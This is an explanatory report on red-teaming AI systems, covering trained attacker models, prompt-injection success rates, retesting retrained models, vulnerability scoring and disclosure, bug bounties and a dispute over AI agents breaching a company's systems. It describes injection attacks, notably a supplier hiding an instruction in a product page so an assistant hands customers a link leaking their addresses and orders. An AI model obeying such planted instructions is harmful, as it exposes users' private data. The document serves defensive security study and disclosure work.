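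OpenAI trained its newer attacker, GPT-Red, together with a varied group of defending models so that it wouldn't specialise in the quirks of one. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful attack that followed the rules of the scenario, and a defender for resisting the attack and completing its task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, share He and colleagues' concern about variety, because a model trained on a limited set of attacks can learn those patterns and remain vulnerable to others.

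OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its attacker, also called GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red also found a type of injection that imitates the target model's own reasoning. These injections succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of normal abilities and no increase in needless refusals.

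Sol's improvement looks smaller against independent attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5, according to Schneier on Security. This doesn't contradict the 0.05% figure, which is for direct injections, because the benchmark uses indirect ones. GPT-5.5 had also already benefited from earlier versions of GPT-Red. Still, a model's score against the attacker that helped train it is a poor predictor of how it will do against others.

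Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning against injections. For Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, it reports an attack success rate of about 1% for an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment, which it still calls a "meaningful risk". Willison (2026), an independent developer, thinks such training makes attacks much harder. He still advises against using these models in production where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out a better attack.

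### Retesting a retrained model

Retraining can change how a model responds to anything, including requests unrelated to the attack, so the retailer has to retest much more than the weakness it wanted to fix.

| What to retest | Why | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks in new words | The model may have learned only the wording | Several versions of the kettle page |
| New attacks adapted to the new model | Replayed attacks made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was | Testers spend two days on the new assistant |
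| Strategies and tools left out of training | The model may resist only familiar tricks | An injection in a delivery notice |
| Ordinary tasks, with and without an attack | The agent may give up too easily | Comparing two kettles when one page contains an injection |
| Harmless text with commands in it | The agent may treat every command as an attack | "Return the kettle in its original box" |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | The model may refuse too much | Whether descaler is poisonous to a dog |
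| Other safety behaviour | It may have changed without anyone intending it | A customer who mentions suicide |
| Alarms | The model's normal behaviour has changed | Usual number of tool calls per conversation |

Claude Fable 5 shows why the table includes a test of other safety behaviour. Anthropic reports that a closely related model, Mythos 5, had the best result until then on Gray Swan's prompt-injection test. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Nothing indicates that the injection training caused this, but a team that retested only for injections would have missed it. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing its own chat service's system prompt while it worked on a training fix. A company that runs the model under a different system prompt would have to check these conversations itself.

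The blue team may also need to adjust its alarms after retraining. If the retrained assistant checks each page more carefully and makes more product searches, an alarm based on the old number of tool calls may go off constantly. If it makes fewer searches, the alarm may miss an attack. Staff should measure the new baseline on a test copy before release, then rerun the purple-team exercise to see whether the alarms still work.

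All this takes time, so the retailer needs a quicker repair for an attack already under way. It can switch off a tool or tighten a spending limit the same day and decide later whether to retrain. If the retrained version resists the attack but completes only 170 of the 200 everyday requests, it falls below the retailer's minimum of 190. The retailer should then keep the old version and the tighter limit, and record the attack as an open risk under a named manager.

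## Do AI systems need their own red teams and their own vulnerability reporting?

After its tests and repairs, the retailer still has a list of open risks. Somebody has to keep looking for new ones, and an outsider who finds a flaw needs to know where to report it. Companies already have red teams and reporting procedures for ordinary software, but researchers and officials disagree about whether AI systems should have separate ones.

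### The case for a single discipline

Sinha and colleagues regard AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the web server, so a team that tests only one of them isn't imitating a real attacker. Cyber red teams have also adapted before, to the internet and to cloud services. They already have threat models, rules of engagement and disclosure procedures, and extending these to AI should be quicker and cheaper than starting again.

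Their main evidence is an earlier review, by most of the same researchers, of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the client beforehand, scanning for weaknesses, analysing the results of a scan or breaking into ordinary software.

The striking gap in the literature may partly come from how people label papers. A paper about an attack on a model is likely to count as AI red teaming, whoever carried out the attack. Publications are also an imperfect guide to practice, because clients usually keep the results of security tests confidential. So although the review is good evidence that the two groups write separately, it is weaker evidence that they work separately. Microsoft's AI red team, for example, found an outdated video program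 by conventional means.

Spring and Bawa, writing on behalf of the US agency CISA in *AI Red Teaming*, similarly argue that organisations should adapt the software testing they already do and avoid building a parallel process for AI. Software testers have long had to consider safety as well as security. In 1986, faults in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Engineers who test automatic brakes already check how the software responds to unexpected pedestrians and slick roads. Ordinary programs can be erratic too. The Therac-25 had a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, and such errors are often hard to reproduce.

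Spring and Bawa's examples show that testers can handle intermittent faults. But a programmer who finds a race condition can remove it by changing the code, and nobody can remove a model's tendency to follow planted instructions that way. They also appeal to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding how every program will behave. Models and ordinary software still differ, because people can prove useful things about particular programs, as they did for the seL4 kernel.

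### The case for separate institutions

The opposing view is that AI differs in kind from other software, and that each field should concentrate on its own problems. Some proponents want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws. Others want separate bug bounties for AI (schemes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws), with different rules. They worry that security staff would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

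Google's early experience gives some support to the case for separate AI vulnerability reporting. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains why Google left jailbreaks out of its bounty. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who tries it, which makes the harm to users hard to judge. Google pays whoever reports a flaw first, but its staff could not easily tell whether two jailbreaks were the same flaw. The number of jailbreaks that work on a given model may also be unlimited. Even for flaws the bounty covered, a clear report with a video was sometimes not enough to confirm the problem. If an attack failed when staff tried it, they couldn't know whether the report was wrong, they had made a mistake, or the attack worked only about once in a hundred tries.

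But the same programme also suggests that ordinary procedures work well enough for AI flaws that resemble ordinary flaws. It received more than 140 reports in its first year, and about one in six led a product team to take action, much the same rate as in Google's wider bounty programme. The rate provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because Google had excluded them.

Sinha and colleagues reply that a system's security depends on how its parts interact. Safe parts can form an unsafe system, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. This answer works well for the retailer's refunds, where ordinary code can stop whatever the assistant requests, but poorly when a visitor gets the assistant to explain how to make a poison, because the harmful answer comes straight from the model.

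### What both sides leave out

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that both fields have turned red teaming into a search for technical flaws. They say it began as an exercise in critical thinking, in which a team questions a plan before anyone carries it out. For example, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions after failing to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

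Under one proposal, red teams would follow an AI system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. Later, it would look at how people collect the data, how they would notice a gradual decline, and what happens to stored data when the system is shut down. It would also examine the incentives of the people involved.

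At the retailer, such a team might discover that staff who review held refunds earn a bonus for clearing the queue quickly. The bonus would lead them to approve doubtful claims, and the fraud classifier would learn from those approvals. A penetration tester could spend ten days attacking the classifier without learning about the bonus, and changing the bonus might do more good than retraining the classifier.

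The criticism is fairer to AI red teaming than to cyber red teaming, since Majumdar and colleagues themselves note that cyber red teams try to enter buildings and trick employees. Their framework is also untested, and a team that examined everything from business strategy to old backups would need far more time than most companies would pay for. They want AI red teams to borrow from computer security, but concede that the borrowed practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting.

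### Naming and classifying a flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the developer time to fix it and then publishes. People use three shared systems to describe flaws. CVE gives each publicly known flaw a unique number and records the affected product and usually the affected versions. CWE catalogues types of weakness, such as SQL injection. CVSS scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on answers to a set of questions about it. When a new CVE appears, the retailer's staff can check whether they run an affected version, judge the urgency from the score and install the fix.

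CVE already works for many flaws in the software around a model. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* describes three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot that received CVE numbers in May 2026. Microsoft dealt with all three in its own service. In such cases the CVE number is mainly a public record, because customers have no version to check and nothing to install.

A weakness in the model itself fits less well, because there may never be a fixed version. If the developer of an open-weight model releases a more resistant one, the old copies stay in use. The retailer has also changed its copy by fine-tuning it, so its staff would have to test whether a reported attack still works.

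The same weakness can also appear in models from different companies. Sinha and colleagues mention a method for extracting training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. To prevent this, Majumdar and colleagues support centres that would pass each report to everyone it concerns. Reports could carry tags, and Meta, for instance, could subscribe to the tag for its Llama 3.3 model. This is a sensible idea, but it would mostly improve how reports are distributed, and an existing disclosure centre could do that.

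Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class, like an entry in CWE, and each case of it as a separate flaw, like a CVE. CWE has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. For the retailer, the class would be "the model follows instructions in retrieved text", and the flaw would be "the code removes refund access too late". A developer can fix and close the flaw while the class stays open. But this requires a way to count cases, and Google's trouble with duplicate jailbreaks suggests there is none when two attacks differ only in wording.

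### Scoring a planted link

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a product page, and the assistant gives a customer a link that contains the customer's address and recent orders. If the customer clicks it, the supplier receives those details. In tests, the assistant produces the link in 7 of 50 conversations (14%). The scores for this flaw in the table use CVSS 3.1, an older version that many organisations still use.

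| CVSS question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The supplier only has to edit a web page |
| Attack complexity | Low or high | The attack works 14% of the time |
| Privileges required | Low | The attacker needs a supplier's account |
| User interaction | Required | The customer has to click |
| Scope | Unchanged | The assistant could already read these orders |
| Confidentiality | High | Addresses and orders reach the attacker |
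| Integrity and availability | None | No records change and nothing stops working |

The score is 5.7 with low complexity and 4.8 with high complexity, both of which count as medium severity. With low complexity, an analyst who rated the loss of confidentiality as low because each click exposes only one customer would get 3.5, which counts as low severity.

CVSS doesn't measure how often an attack works. Its closest metric is attack complexity, which is high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. Race conditions are a standard example, which gives a precedent for choosing "high" here. But the supplier doesn't need to succeed with any particular person. If 1,000 customers ask about the kettle, about 140 will receive the link. Complexity can also only be "low" or "high", so an attack that works 14% of the time could get the same score as one that works 0.1% of the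 time. The retailer should record the number of attempts and successes next to the score.

Microsoft's own severity scale for AI flaws rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data as "Important" if the victim has to do something, such as click, and "Critical", the top grade, if not. If the customer's browser loaded the link automatically, as it does with pictures, the flaw would move from Important to Critical, but its CVSS score would rise only from 5.7 to 6.5 and stay medium. Managers could therefore set different priorities depending on which scale they used.

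Neither scale suits every kind of harm. Instructions for a poison would score zero on CVSS, since the retailer's own systems lose no confidentiality, integrity or availability. Microsoft lists harmful content separately and decides only whether an issue is in scope for investigation, without grading its severity. It grades evasion by the same criteria as prompt injection. A fraudster who splits a refund claim doesn't take another user's data or act on another user's behalf, so the attack would count only as influencing the model's output, however much money the retailer lost. The retailer would do better to rate that flaw by its likely cost.

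### How long to keep a flaw secret

For ordinary software, the time between a private report and publication is getting shorter. When Anthropic reported a flaw in another organisation's software, it used to allow 90 days before publication. It is cutting this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the new deadlines start in 2027 and are shorter because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

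Sinha and colleagues expect that unpatchable AI flaws may need longer disclosure deadlines, with more organisations involved. That is reasonable for these flaws, because putting pressure on a developer doesn't help when nobody knows how to make a fix. Short deadlines are reasonable when the developer can write one. For a weakness in a model, researchers could withhold the exact wording that works but publish the type of attack early, so that companies can restrict their tools.

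Many flaws in AI products are ordinary ones that developers could fix but haven't. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had identified publicly, but many of those reported privately still had no fix. A separate centre for AI flaws would not obviously get them fixed faster.

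### What companies pay for

OpenAI runs two public programmes, one for security and one for safety. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched the safety programme, which pays for reports of flaws that could cause real harm even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities. These include indirect prompt injections that make a user's agent do something harmful or leak the user's data, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

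The 50% rule avoids much of Google's difficulty in reproducing reported attacks. If an attack works half the time, staff who try it five times have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. For an attack that works 1% of the time, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. The rule makes reports easier to check, but it is a bad measure of danger. The planted link, with a 14% success rate, would not qualify even though it would reach 140 of every 1,000 customers. The retailer could accept lower rates and ask researchers to send a log of all their attempts.

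Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised in April 2026, pays awards of $250 to $30,000. A prompt injection qualifies only if it harms someone other than the attacker. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for revealing the system prompt or for harmful content, which researchers can report separately. It refers those who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. Manipulating a model's output earns at most $8,000, the same as a common type of website flaw. Code injection and unsafe loading of data (the kind of flaw that malicious pickle files exploit) can earn up to $30,000. A report that fits several categories earns the highest applicable award, so researchers have a reason to show what an injection leads to.

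Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product with the EchoLeak flaw, had a separate bounty in February and March 2026. Microsoft says only participants in a live hacking event could earn awards.

Google launched a dedicated bug bounty programme for AI in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). It covers harmful actions by an AI system, theft of sensitive data, help with phishing and theft of models (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). The highest basic award is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000. By the time of the launch, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products. That is a small part of what it pays outside researchers, which came to over $17 million across all programmes in 2025 (Google, *VRP 2025 Year in Review*).

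Google also had a category for flaws that it could not simply remove. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which often comes with a useful feature. Google usually keeps such a feature and adds protections against large-scale misuse. A language model that reads web pages fits this description fairly well. Bounty staff can therefore accept a report without promising to remove the weakness, and they don't need a new discipline to do so.

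### Protection for researchers

A researcher who attacks a company's system without permission may break the law or lose their account. Companies can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Microsoft applies one to its bounties. Brown and Jaycox point out that Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational and scientific purposes, among others. But Sinha and colleagues report that leading model providers' usage policies often do not protect good-faith security research.

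They propose that the company grant reasonable legal protection, explain how to disclose flaws and let researchers publish after a waiting period. Researchers should stay within the agreed limits and report what they find. Majumdar and colleagues similarly want standard report forms and a safe harbour for AI red teamers who follow good-faith rules.

A company can make this promise only for itself. If someone the retailer invited to test its assistant breaks into the payment firm's systems, the retailer's safe harbour doesn't bind the payment firm. OpenAI therefore requires anyone who tests connections made through the Model Context Protocol to follow the terms of the other companies involved.

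### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through flaws in other companies' business software. According to Cathedral's draft report, as described in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages. Anthropic said the researchers had earlier spent several days trying and failing to breach its own software directly.

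Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude.

The route was entirely conventional and led to data that an attacker could use. A team that sent prompts to Claude for a month would not have found it. The case supports Sinha and colleagues' point about the weakest link, at least for AI companies. It does not show whether cyber red teams can test models, since the agents never successfully attacked one.

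The tests took place under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the accusation is justified. Both companies have reasons to present the episode favourably, since Cathedral sells AI-driven security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect.

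Defenders need a full account of what a researcher did because an intrusion by a researcher leaves the same traces as one by a criminal. If the retailer's blue team finds 40 suspicious logins and a researcher admits to 30, it has to treat the other 10 as a real attack. AI agents make it harder for researchers to give a full account, since an agent can try thousands of routes in a night and its operator may not have read every step. Bounty rules could require researchers to submit a complete log of their agents' actions with the report.

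The rules should also cover attack routes that lead through somebody else's software. Microsoft now also pays for reports of flaws in third-party code, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. The retailer can't authorise attacks on its suppliers, but it can ask researchers to stop at the boundary and report what they suspect, and it can pay for those reports.

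### One team or two?

Nobody appears to have compared a combined team with two separate ones. The available evidence concerns which skills people need. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, needed both software flaws and a hijacked model. If one team had tested only the software and another only the model, each might have reported findings that looked harmless. Somebody has to see both sets of findings, but the software and model specialists don't need to have the same manager.

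Red teams also need more than technical skills. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most company employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about whether a system could help someone make weapons. A company rarely needs these experts every week, so it makes more sense to bring them in for particular tests than to employ them permanently.

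A large developer has enough work to justify separate groups, provided that reports can move between them. OpenAI's safety and security teams both sort incoming reports and can move them between programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme doesn't have to start again. CISA has gone further towards a single team. According to Spring and Bawa, CISA's existing security evaluation services now include AI systems, and partners have begun asking the agency for penetration tests of language models.

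Two teams would be wasteful for the retailer because it has only one assistant and one classifier. Its web tester, its model specialist and the colleague from customer service can work as one team. It also needs only one address for outside reports. Whoever reads a report can first ask whether ordinary code could have prevented the harm. If so, the report goes to a developer with a deadline for the repair. If not, it goes to the manager responsible for the assistant's open risks, and the reply to the researcher should admit that the weakness may remain.
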